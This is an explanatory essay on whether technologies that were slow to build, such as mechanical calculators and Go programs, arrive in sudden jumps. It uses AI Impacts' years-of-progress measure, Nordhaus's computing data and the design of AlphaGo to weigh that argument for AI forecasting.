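# Discontinuous progress in technology: whether systems that were slow to build predict sudden jumps in AI

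## The question and how a jump is measured

Most technologies improve in small steps. Each record-breaking ship is a little larger than the one before, and each year's chess programs beat slightly better players. Occasionally a new device performs far better than the old rate of improvement would have produced by then, as the first nuclear weapons did in 1945. Researchers call this a discontinuity. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that the small research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020, was meant to help judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level gradually or in a jump.

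The slow-start argument for a jump begins with how long some machines took to build. Inventors struggled for generations to build mechanical calculators, and programmers struggled for decades to write programs that played the board game Go well. Once these machines worked, they went on to outperform every human. Some people infer that a technology that stays hard to build for a long time is likely to arrive far above the level of whatever it replaces. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, so by analogy it too should arrive suddenly and far ahead of people.

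People who forecast AI care about the answer for two main reasons. The first is that if AI approaches human level along an existing trend, the trend gives them some warning. If it arrives in a large jump, the trend is little help in predicting the date, and AI Impacts suggests that researchers should then work on how to prepare or be warned, and spend less effort on estimating when present trends will reach human level. The second reason is that a developer whose system is far ahead of every rival's might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that outcome arguably requires a large discontinuity at some point.

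### Four claims in one

The slow-start argument runs together four claims about a technology:

- it was hard to build for a long time;
- it ended far above human level;
- it got there suddenly;
- it came earlier than people forecast.

None of these implies any of the others. For example, programmers worked on chess programs for decades, and the programs now beat every human player. According to Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, they took about four decades to progress from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So a technology can be hard to build and end up superhuman without arriving suddenly. The blogger Scott Alexander had once found it convincing that AI would pass quickly through the human level, and had cited Go in support. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he compared that view with Katja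 Grace's evidence on chess and other fields, which he found very convincing, and was left looking for a way to reconcile the two.

How far a machine surpasses human level depends partly on how bad humans are at the task, so superhuman performance is also weak evidence of how difficult the task is. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* explains that even crude machines like calculators and bulldozers easily outdo us because evolution never shaped people to multiply large numbers or move huge piles of dirt.

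A jump can happen without a long struggle beforehand. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission when the atomic bomb arrived, and according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), people seem to have understood that such a weapon was possible only when it was already well worth a huge effort to build one. A jump can also end below human level, as it would if a translation program went overnight from useless to mediocre.

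Forecasts depend on the forecaster as much as on the technology, and some jumps are foreseeable. In 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile raised the record speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic from 288 knots to about 10,000, or roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace argues that anyone who had noticed that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the transatlantic record would jump once rockets could fly that far.

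A result can also surprise forecasters while staying close to its trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Early in 2026 the record was about five hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. A month later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 measured at about 12 hours, already half the year-end forecast. Yet Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the model only slightly above the trend line and well within the margin of error. On the stricter test of 80% success, it was on the line or a little below.

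### Years of progress

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation, and states its size in years: how early did the result come, relative to the past trend? Suppose a metric (the quantity whose progress is tracked) last stood at *y₀*, has been growing by *r* units a year, and reaches *y₁* after *t* more years. Then

size of the discontinuity = (*y₁* − *y₀*) / *r* − *t*.

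AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because of the subtraction at the end, a sudden gain that only returns a stalled technology to its old trend does not count as a jump. If the same metric stands still for a century and then gains 200 units at once, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate after 100 years without any, so the discontinuity is zero.

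A stall can also make a jump look larger. If researchers calculate *r* from measurements taken during the flat years, the rate is close to zero, so even a modest step counts as centuries of progress. At 0.1 units a year, for example, a gain of 20 units is 200 years of progress. A technology that was stuck for a long time may therefore look discontinuous or smooth depending only on how researchers treat its data. This is a problem for the slow-start argument because its main examples are technologies that were stuck.

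AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It doesn't label smaller ones, such as the one from a 2007 chess program that came a little over five years early. When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point can be a century ahead of the best-guess line without being much of a surprise. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. It acknowledges that researchers make this judgement by eye.

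The ten-year threshold suits ships and bridges better than software. On a metric that doubles every seven months, a result ten years early would have to be more than 100,000 times better than expected. Researchers who apply the same idea to current AI measure jumps in months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of a trend that began in early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. AI Impacts would have no label for a jump that small, but Epoch AI still judged it a major advance in the ability to exploit software flaws. "No discontinuity of more than ten years" is therefore a fairly weak finding about a field that moves this fast.

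### Which curve, which metric

The formula above assumes that progress adds the same amount each year. Many technologies grow by a constant percentage instead, so the expected gain gets larger every year. If the metric in the example had climbed from 100 to 600 units over the previous 250 years, a linear trend would be 2 units a year, and the step to 800 would be a 95-year discontinuity. An exponential trend over the same period would be about 0.72% a year. At that rate the metric would take only 40 years to get from 600 to 800, and the discontinuity would shrink to 35 years.

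AI Impacts uses one of these two curves unless the data very clearly follow another, and favors the exponential in doubtful cases. It switches to a steeper expected rate only after two surprising points in a row.

The choice of curve can decide whether there was a notable jump. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, used as a stand-in for ships in general, it came about 400 years early on a linear or exponential trend. But warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace points out that it could hardly have been earlier, since the curve reached infinity only about that many years later. Nuño Sempere met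 the same difficulty in *Discontinuous Progress* with records for the time needed to travel round the world. His two estimates for a jump in 1931 are 11 years and 40.5 years. One of his models predicts the first cosmonaut's record to within a year, though the same model would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years that figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, a discontinuity of some 7,000 years. The same weapons were not clearly an improvement in cost for a given explosive effect, although AI Impacts calls the evidence on cost weak. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also of 1858, needed 16 hours to send 98 words. It beat the fastest ship by enough to produce a discontinuity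 of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but the ship was faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts distinguishes features of a technology, such as a ship's size, from performance proxies, which are metrics close to what the technology is for, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. Jumps in features may mean little. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it apparently never sailed with full holds, and it lost money for years. Performance proxies are the fairer test of the slow-start argument, because that argument is about outdoing what a technology replaces.

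### Metrics that start at zero

Some metrics have no past trend. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, which was zero, so the discontinuity is infinitely large. Every new invention produces this kind of jump in the number of copies that exist, so AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its count and treats them separately.

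Some of them are less trivial than the scooter. The first aeroplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to it through flying machines the size of an albatross. AI Impacts doubts that a new technology could start equally high on a metric that matters, because people have usually pursued any important goal by other means before, so a broader metric with a history exists. For example, people had other forms of transport before scooters. AI Impacts concedes that it may have failed to look properly at very broad metrics.

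The broader metric is also the natural one for machines that take over human work. The speed of the best adding machine is zero until somebody builds one, but correct sums have had a cost for as long as bookkeeping has existed. Measured by that cost, the first working machine is a jump only if it beats a clerk by a wide margin, and a machine slower or more expensive than a clerk does not change the metric. Much of the disagreement about whether a long-awaited machine "arrived suddenly" arises because people have different metrics in mind.

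### Fast progress without a jump

A discontinuity is a departure from a trend, so rapid progress along a steep trend doesn't count as one. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. AI Impacts still found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured the record against a straight line through its whole history. When the same history is split into several shorter trends, it contains four, the largest of 25 years. Conversely, a large discontinuity on a very slow trend may be a small change in absolute terms.

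Recent AI progress is an example of a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around 2024, apparently with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A steeper slope makes later results arrive sooner without putting any single model far above the trend line.

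The distinction matters most for what forecasters call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In one familiar scenario, AI systems improve their successors, which improve theirs in turn, each round quicker than the last. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, though people living through it might find the difference hard to see. Takeoff could therefore be continuous but still fast enough to leave little time to react.

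A smooth line on a graph also doesn't guarantee smooth effects in the world. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but argues that nobody knows what height of the line corresponds to the outcomes people care about. A model exactly on trend may still be the first one good enough to replace the person doing the job.

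## Mechanical calculators from 1642 to the electronic computer

Calculators are the oldest example behind the slow-start argument. Leonardo da Vinci sketched an adding machine around 1502, but it probably would not have worked, according to Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI* notes that a smart watch now adds numbers billions of times faster than any human. For most of the time in between, calculating machines were made of gears, and for most of that period they had little advantage over a clerk with a pen.

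### Why gears struggle to carry

A simple adding machine has one wheel for each column of figures, and each wheel shows the digits 0 to 9. To add 3 in the units column, the operator turns the units wheel three places. Turning a wheel must not move any other wheel unless it passes 9, when the wheel to its left must move exactly one place.

Adding 1 to 9999 shows why carrying is difficult. The units wheel turns from 9 to 0 and must move the tens wheel on by one. The tens wheel also turns from 9 to 0, and the carry continues through the hundreds and thousands wheels until a fifth wheel shows 1. If plain gears link the wheels, the finger on the units wheel must supply the force to turn all five at once. Any looseness between the gears also adds up along the chain, so the last wheel may stop between two digits, and both problems get worse with longer numbers.

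Blaise Pascal's machine of 1642, the oldest that survives, stored the force needed to carry a digit in advance. As a wheel turned from 0 towards 9, it slowly lifted a small weighted arm. When the wheel passed from 9 to 0, the arm dropped and pushed the next wheel forward one place. At 9999 all the arms were already raised, so adding one made them fall in sequence, and the operator had to move only the first wheel. *The Prehistory of Computing II*, a history of early calculating devices, calls this the first successful mechanical carry. It also says the machine wasn't very useful, because people could already add without much trouble and setting the numbers on the dials took far more time than the machine saved.

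Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a machine that could multiply by adding the same number repeatedly. His main invention for it was the stepped drum, a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths. A small gear slides along the drum. When the operator sets the gear to 7, it meets seven of the teeth, so each full turn of the drum moves the result wheel seven places. To multiply a number by 5, the operator sets it once and turns the drum five times.

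The drum made it easier to enter a number repeatedly, but it didn't help with carrying. In Leibniz's machine of 1694, every column carried at the same instant in each cycle. When the operator added 1 to 9999, the tens wheel received its carry and rolled over to 0 too late to pass a carry to the hundreds wheel in the same cycle. The operator had to run more cycles until the last carry had gone through, and an indicator showed when this was necessary. Later designers staggered the carries so that each column finished before the next one was due. Leibniz worked on the machine for about 40 years, but nobody put it to practical use in his lifetime. Nordhaus estimates that inventors had produced a total of 53 working calculating machines by 1800.

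### The arithmometer

Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar, the director of a French insurance company, patented his arithmometer in 1820. It used Leibniz's drum and is usually called the first commercially successful calculator. *The Prehistory of Computing II* explains that Thomas succeeded where Leibniz had failed because toolmakers had learned to cut metal far more precisely. The Computer History Museum's *Thomas Arithmometer* likewise describes the machine as a combination of Leibniz's drum and the manufacturing of the industrial revolution.

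Even with better tools, the arithmometer started much more slowly than the usual accounts suggest, according to *Making the arithmometer count*, Johnston's (1997) study of its first half-century. A surviving example of the 1821 design has sliders for only three figures, and the operator drove it by pulling a silk ribbon. After some favourable early reports, the machine seems to have dropped out of sight for over 20 years. Thomas showed an arithmometer again in 1844 and then changed almost everything about it. He replaced the ribbon with a crank and, in 1852, removed a device that had counted the turns during multiplication, which made the machine simpler but less capable. He redesigned the carry more often than any other part. Johnston counts at least five carry mechanisms up to the 1860s, which Thomas introduced after critics had publicly called the carry delicate.

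The arithmometer was not clearly ahead of other calculators either. At the French national exhibition of 1844, the jury preferred the machines of Didier Roth, a doctor. In 1849 it gave the gold medal to a rival called the arithmaurel and the silver to Thomas. The jury at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851 ranked the arithmometer below a machine by Israel Staffel, a watchmaker from Warsaw.

The English engineer Henry Brunel paid the equivalent of almost $2,000 in today's money for an arithmometer, according to Shady Characters (2023). Thomas's sales figures are less certain. Nordhaus cites records of 500 arithmometers by 1865, but his own table lists only 330 calculators of every make by 1870. Serial numbers support the higher figure. The Science Museum Group's *Colmar arithmometer* is number 696 and dates from 1867. A collector's page, *Arithmomètre de Thomas*, describes number 2158,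 from 1884. If the numbers ran in sequence, the firm made about 86 machines a year between those dates.

Some accounts date the start of commercial production to around 1850, while the Science Museum Group puts it in the 1860s. Johnston dates wide acceptance to no earlier than the late 1870s, when a German manufacturer first thought the machine worth copying. This was more than 50 years after the patent and about 230 years after Pascal's calculator.

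### Keys and motors

The operator of an arithmometer had to set each digit with a slider, which was slow. In the mid-1880s two Americans, Dorr Felt and William Burroughs, built machines with a column of keys for each place, so that a clerk could enter a digit by pressing one key. These machines sold in much larger numbers than the arithmometer. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 820 calculators of all kinds in the 1880s, 6,700 in the 1890s, 120,000 in the 1900s and 780,000 in the 1910s.

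The gain in speed was much smaller than the gain in sales. In 1909 the Burroughs company published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to write out and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Burroughs had an obvious interest in the result, and the task suited its machine, which printed the list as it added. Part of the sixfold advantage therefore came from printing the figures instead of writing them.

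The machines were also expensive. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of his study, lists the 1905 Burroughs Model 9 at $359 in an appendix. That was about 45 weeks' pay for the clerk in the company's comparison, who earned $8 a week.

Mechanical calculators got little faster at addition between 1905 and 1935. Nordhaus's appendix lists the 1905 Burroughs and the Marchant Model M, a desk calculator of 1935, at the same speed, about one addition every three seconds. The Marchant was faster at multiplication, which took it 10 seconds where the Burroughs needed 50. Multiplication improved more than addition probably because somebody still had to type in every number. A faster mechanism can save time on the repeated additions inside a multiplication, but nearly all the time spent adding a column goes on typing.

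### The Tokyo contest of 1946

In November 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* staged a contest in Tokyo between an abacus and an electric calculator. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry, competed against Private Thomas Wood, who had won an arithmetic contest to find the most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory* lists the results, shown below as times in seconds for each heat.

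| Event | Matsuzaki, abacus | Wood, electric calculator | Point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 74.9, 76 | 120.2, 118 | Abacus |
| Five subtractions | 60.4, 60.8, 60 | 90, 95, 82 | Abacus |
| Five multiplications | 104.6, 79, 134.4 | 142, 80, 113.6 | Calculator |
| Five divisions | 96.6, 83, 81 | 108, 79, 85 | Abacus |
| A mixed set of problems | 81 | 86 | Abacus |

The abacus won by four points to one, with a large lead in addition and subtraction and a slight one in division. Wood took the point for multiplication, but Kojima's table lists both men as defeated in the first heat of that event, so one of its entries must be wrong. The calculator was no more reliable than the abacus, as each man got 40 of 45 answers right across the subtraction, multiplication and division heats.

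Accounts of the contest differ slightly on its date and the abacus's winning margin. Kojima dates it to 12 November but quotes a newspaper report that it took place on a Monday, which was the 11th. The Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator* also gives the 11th. A newspaper caption, *Ancient Machine Wins*, gave the abacus an average lead of about 30 seconds, but the times in Kojima's table work out to a lead of about 17 seconds per heat.

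Matsuzaki was a champion. Nordhaus estimates that a champion had about four and a half times the computing power of a person working with pen and paper, while somebody who had just passed the lowest Japanese licensing examination was only about 10% faster than pen and paper. An ordinary office therefore had good reason to buy calculators. But Wood was also an expert, and his machine was up to date, so three centuries after Pascal the best abacus user could still add faster than a good operator with a good calculator. Nordhaus also estimates that the addition event involved about as many digits as the Burroughs comparison of 1909, which took 90 seconds on the Burroughs. Wood took about 120. The two tests were not identical, but they provide no evidence that adding machines had become faster in 37 years.

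### Relays and vacuum tubes

When Matsuzaki won, ENIAC, an electronic machine in the United States, could already add more than a thousand times faster than either man. The shift to electrical switches had begun a few years earlier with relays, which an electric current opens and closes. Konrad Zuse's Z3, finished in Germany in 1941, and the Harvard Mark I of 1944 both used them. ENIAC, which its builders presented in 1946, used vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts.

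The figures below come from Nordhaus's 2002 appendix. The speed score combines addition and multiplication where he had data for both. The cost column gives the cost of a fixed amount of calculation, with a clerk at 1890 wages set to 100.

| Method | Year | Additions per second | Price when new | Speed score (by hand = 1) | Cost (by hand = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1890 | 0.07 | – | 1 | 100 |
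| Odhner calculator | 1874 | 0.06 | $196 | 2.8 | 22 |
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | 0.3 | $359 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | 0.3 | $377 | 4.6 | 56 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | 1.7 | $6,500, without labour | 69 | 8 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | 3.3 | $200,000 | 89 | 93 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 5,000 | $487,000 | 40,000 | 0.4 |

The Odhner, a hand-cranked machine from Russia, did slightly fewer additions per second than a person, but its numbers had eight digits and the person's had five. Nordhaus scores the Marchant too low. He gives it exactly the same score as a 1919 adding machine that multiplied a fifth as fast, so he seems to have counted only its additions.

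The Harvard Mark I was one of the fastest calculating machines in the world, but it was so expensive that each calculation cost about as much as one done by a clerk in 1890. Clerks earned more by 1944, so the machine still saved some money. This comparison depends on the Mark I's price, which is uncertain. Nordhaus found estimates of up to $500,000 and used $200,000.

The Mark I and the Z3 could read a list of instructions and carry them out in order, which no desk calculator could do, so an operator no longer had to perform each step. A machine that added 5,000 times a second would have been idle nearly all the time if somebody had to type in each number. ENIAC could have made the 50 additions of the Tokyo contest in a hundredth of a second, but only after the numbers had been entered. Its speed was useful for long calculations, in which each result feeds the next, and much less useful for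 adding up a shop's receipts.

Zuse, Harvard and the ENIAC team each built a single machine, so offices went on using mechanical calculators for years. Relays also stayed in use longer than this sequence suggests. Toshio Kashio, a Japanese engineer, read about the Tokyo contest in a newspaper and was more interested in the losing machine, according to Literary Hub's *How Complex Math and Human Innovation Created the Calculator*. In 1957 he and his brother completed a desk-sized calculator with 342 relays, which Casio still presents as the start of its history.

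### How Nordhaus measured two centuries of computing

Judging how early any of these machines came requires a single scale that runs from clerks to computers. Nordhaus built one from 253 devices and set the speed of a person working by hand to 1. That person adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

For simple calculators he began with the time per addition. To compare them with machines that did more, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

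computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The top line measures how much information the machine handles in one operation. Word length is the size, in binary digits, of the numbers the machine works with. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming users add seven times for every multiplication. For machines from the 1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus mostly used a similar formula that also counts the time taken to move data in and out. For later computers, he used standard test programs.

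He calculated costs by spreading each machine's price over its working life. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, 10% interest and 10% annual loss of value, and then added running costs such as the operator's wages.

Joining several measures can introduce errors that grow over time. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague time a modern computer on plain additions and multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test and 410 billion times by the joined measures, which is close for a comparison over such a range. The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found figures for 32 devices and methods from before 1940 and considered 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

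On this scale, the typical machine was 6.5 times as fast as a person in the late nineteenth century, 18 times as fast from 1900 to 1939, and about 1,700 times as fast in the 1940s. Over the same periods, the cost of a fixed amount of calculation, in 2006 dollars, fell from $458 by hand to $146, then $92, then $26.

### How early the machines came

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether calculators were a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, so people who cite the example are usually asserting a jump they haven't measured. Nordhaus's data allow a rough estimate.

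The evidence on the arithmometer is too weak to call it a robust discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards. Nordhaus marks it on his graphs but tabulates only the typical machine of the late nineteenth century, which calculated at about a third of the cost of a clerk. His growth rates imply that this saving took about 30 years to arrive. Converting the saving into years of progress also requires the earlier rate of improvement, and no one has measured how fast the cost of clerks' arithmetic was falling before 1850. If it was falling by 3% a year, the machines came about 8 years early. At 1% a year they came 84 years early, and if it wasn't falling at all, the formula gives an infinite number of years. Sources also disagree about a single early machine by about as much as the whole saving.

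The result is clearer for electronic machines, at least for speed. Among the machines in the 2002 appendix, the speed record rose by about 2.9% a year from the Scheutz difference engine, in use in 1857, to the Harvard Mark I in 1944. ENIAC was about 450 times as fast as the Mark I on the speed score. That gain would have taken about 210 years at the old rate but took two, so ENIAC came roughly 208 years early, which is a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms.

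Nordhaus also lists two electronic machines that came before ENIAC: the Atanasoff–Berry Computer of 1942, built to solve sets of equations, and Colossus, a British codebreaking machine that he dates to 1943. If these count, the Atanasoff–Berry Computer was about 54 years ahead of the earlier trend, and Colossus was a further 110 years ahead. After two such jumps in a row, AI Impacts would have expected much faster progress, and ENIAC would no longer stand out. The Colossus figure is doubtful, since the machine was not built for ordinary arithmetic. But whichever machine was responsible, calculating speed moved more than a century ahead of its trend within about five years.

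The jump in speed was similar for typical machines and record-breaking ones. The median speed rose 94-fold between the machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1940s. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4% a year, that increase would have taken 189 years. The two groups of machines are about 24 years apart, so the 1940s machines were about 165 years ahead of the earlier trend.

The jump in cost is smaller and depends more on the choice of data. The same calculation with median costs gives about 90 years. ENIAC was only about 25 years early if it is compared with the cheapest earlier non-electronic machine in the appendix, a punched-card tabulator of 1907, and with the trend in the half-century before that tabulator, when costs fell by about 4% a year. ENIAC was extremely fast, but it was also extremely expensive, which offset much of the gain in speed. Cost is the better proxy for performance for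 most uses, because an office or a laboratory could always get more arithmetic done by hiring more clerks.

Nordhaus himself writes of a "discontinuity" around the Second World War, but he means a change in the slope of the trend, which his statistical test dates to 1944, rather than a sudden jump. The cost of computing fell by about 0.6% a year before 1945, a rate too small to distinguish from zero in his data, and by about 45% a year in the decade after. The change in slope mattered far more in the end than the jump that came with it, because most of the trillionfold improvement since clerks did the computing came from about 60 years of steady, very rapid progress after ENIAC.

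### Which of the four claims calculators support

Calculators were hard to build. Pascal had a working carry mechanism in 1642, but Thomas was still replacing his own two centuries later.

Electronic computers ended up far above human level at calculation, but the mechanical calculators that inventors had struggled with for so long did not. Pascal's machine, the first to solve the problem of carrying digits, was slower than doing the sum by hand. Nordhaus estimates that even the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten.

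Arithmetic suddenly became much faster some 300 years after Pascal, but the speedup came from vacuum tubes, a different technology that had not taken centuries to develop. Only a few years separate the first electronic machine in Nordhaus's list from ENIAC. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, writes that electronic computers took over a huge range of human abilities in a decade. This fairly describes what the machines could do, but employers adopted them more slowly. NASA still relied on human computers with mechanical calculators for its early space missions in the 1960s.

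The little evidence there is about forecasts suggests that people were disappointed. A sympathetic French report from 1878 included the complaint that the arithmometer had still not taken its rightful place in industry, 58 years after it was patented.

If "arrival" means the first machine that does the job, or the first that sells, calculators arrived close to human level and stayed near it for generations. A defender of the slow-start argument could reply that the technology is mechanised arithmetic in general, which only really began to work with ENIAC, so calculators were hard to build for three centuries and then arrived far above human level. That definition treats every earlier machine as a failure, including the roughly 900,000 that manufacturers had made by 1920, for customers who thought them worth several months of a clerk's wages. It also makes the argument useless for prediction,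 because nobody can tell in advance which working machine will count as the arrival.

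## Go programs and the size of AlphaGo's jump

Go is the other standard example behind the slow-start argument, and progress in Go programs is much easier to measure than progress in calculators. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move at the start of the game, so a 3 dan player can give a 1 dan player two stones and expect an even contest. Programs can play people at the same handicaps, so decades of computer Go can be measured on one scale.

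### Why chess methods failed in Go

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, building a tree of possible games as large as the computer's speed allows. It scores the position at the end of each branch with a formula that mostly adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn. The same method worked in checkers and Othello, according to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), but in Go both the search and the scoring had problems.

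The tree of possible games grows much faster in Go than in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 moves per turn and 150 turns per game for Go. That makes around 10¹²⁴ possible games of chess and 10³⁶⁰ of Go, too many for any computer to search completely. Even looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go.

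Scoring a position was harder still. All Go stones are alike, and each one's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may become clear only 100 moves later. Strong players can often see who is ahead without being able to explain how, so programmers could not turn the judgement into a formula. Go on a 9 by 9 board suggests that scoring was a large part of the difficulty. It has fewer possible positions than chess, about 10³⁸ against 10⁴⁵. Yet in 2014, when chess programs had been superhuman for years, Schaeffer and colleagues rated the best 9 by 9 Go programs as only level with the best professionals.

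### From the first program to strong amateur play

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could not establish how well it played, and concluded only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. They probably passed them earlier, because a program that Bruce Wilcox finished in 1979 could beat weak amateurs. Wilcox built it from patterns in a strong player's games, and the leading programs of the next 25 years also depended heavily on what their programmers knew about Go.

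Go programs improved unevenly. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, played trainee professionals in their early teens, who were about 6 dan. The programs received large handicaps, and the prizes grew as the handicaps shrank. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the leading Go program, Handtalk, played three of these trainees with an 11-stone handicap, winning two games and losing one. Based on those games, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) rates Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a middling amateur.

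Between about 2000 and 2006, faster computers did little to improve Go programs. The extra speed helped chess programs by letting them search deeper, but Go programs had no reliable way to score the positions a deeper search reached.

Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, found a way round the problem in 2006 with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which he introduced in his program Crazy Stone. The program does not need a formula for scoring a position. It plays the rest of the game at random, many times over, and counts the wins. Schaeffer and colleagues describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

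1. Start from the current position and follow promising moves to a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Play random legal moves for both sides from there until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the totals for every position along the path.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

If 73% of random games that begin with one move end in a win, and only 54% of those that begin with another do, the first move is probably better. The program spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well so far, and a few on moves it has hardly tried. When time runs out, it chooses the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials are much stronger evidence than 7 wins in 10. Many processors can also share the simulations, so more computing power began to help again.

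Go programs improved quickly after that. In 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on the small board without a handicap. On the full board, programs beat top professionals with a four-stone handicap: Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional 9 dan, in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat another in 2013. Progress then slowed, and according to the University of Alberta's *computer go*, top professionals could still beat the best programs while giving them three stones just before AlphaGo.

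Over the longer run, Go programs improved fairly steadily. Grace estimated in 2013 that they had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that roughly half of the improvement came from better hardware. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote nearly all of the programs.

Late in 2014 programmers began to use deep neural networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. A network could take a board as an image and predict where an expert would play. The early networks were promising but weak. Without search, the best won 11% of games against Pachi, an open-source program of about 2 dan.

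### How AlphaGo combined networks with search

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo by adding two neural networks to Coulom's tree search. A policy network identified moves worth searching, and a value network estimated who was winning.

DeepMind's researchers first trained the policy network to imitate people. They gave it almost 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the online Go server KGS, and adjusted it to give a high probability to the move the human had played. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. They then had the network play against older copies of itself and made the moves from won games more likely. After a day of this training, the new version won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated people.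 Using no search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi.

The value network took a position and output a single number, the expected result, which programmers had been unable to estimate with a formula. The first attempt failed. Because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, the network memorised the outcomes of its training games, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on those it had trained on. The researchers therefore generated about 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. With this data the two errors were almost equal.

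During a game, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations through its search tree. At each position it followed the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*) / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried three times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 0.1. The search therefore began with the moves an expert would consider and turned to less likely ones only when those had given poor results.

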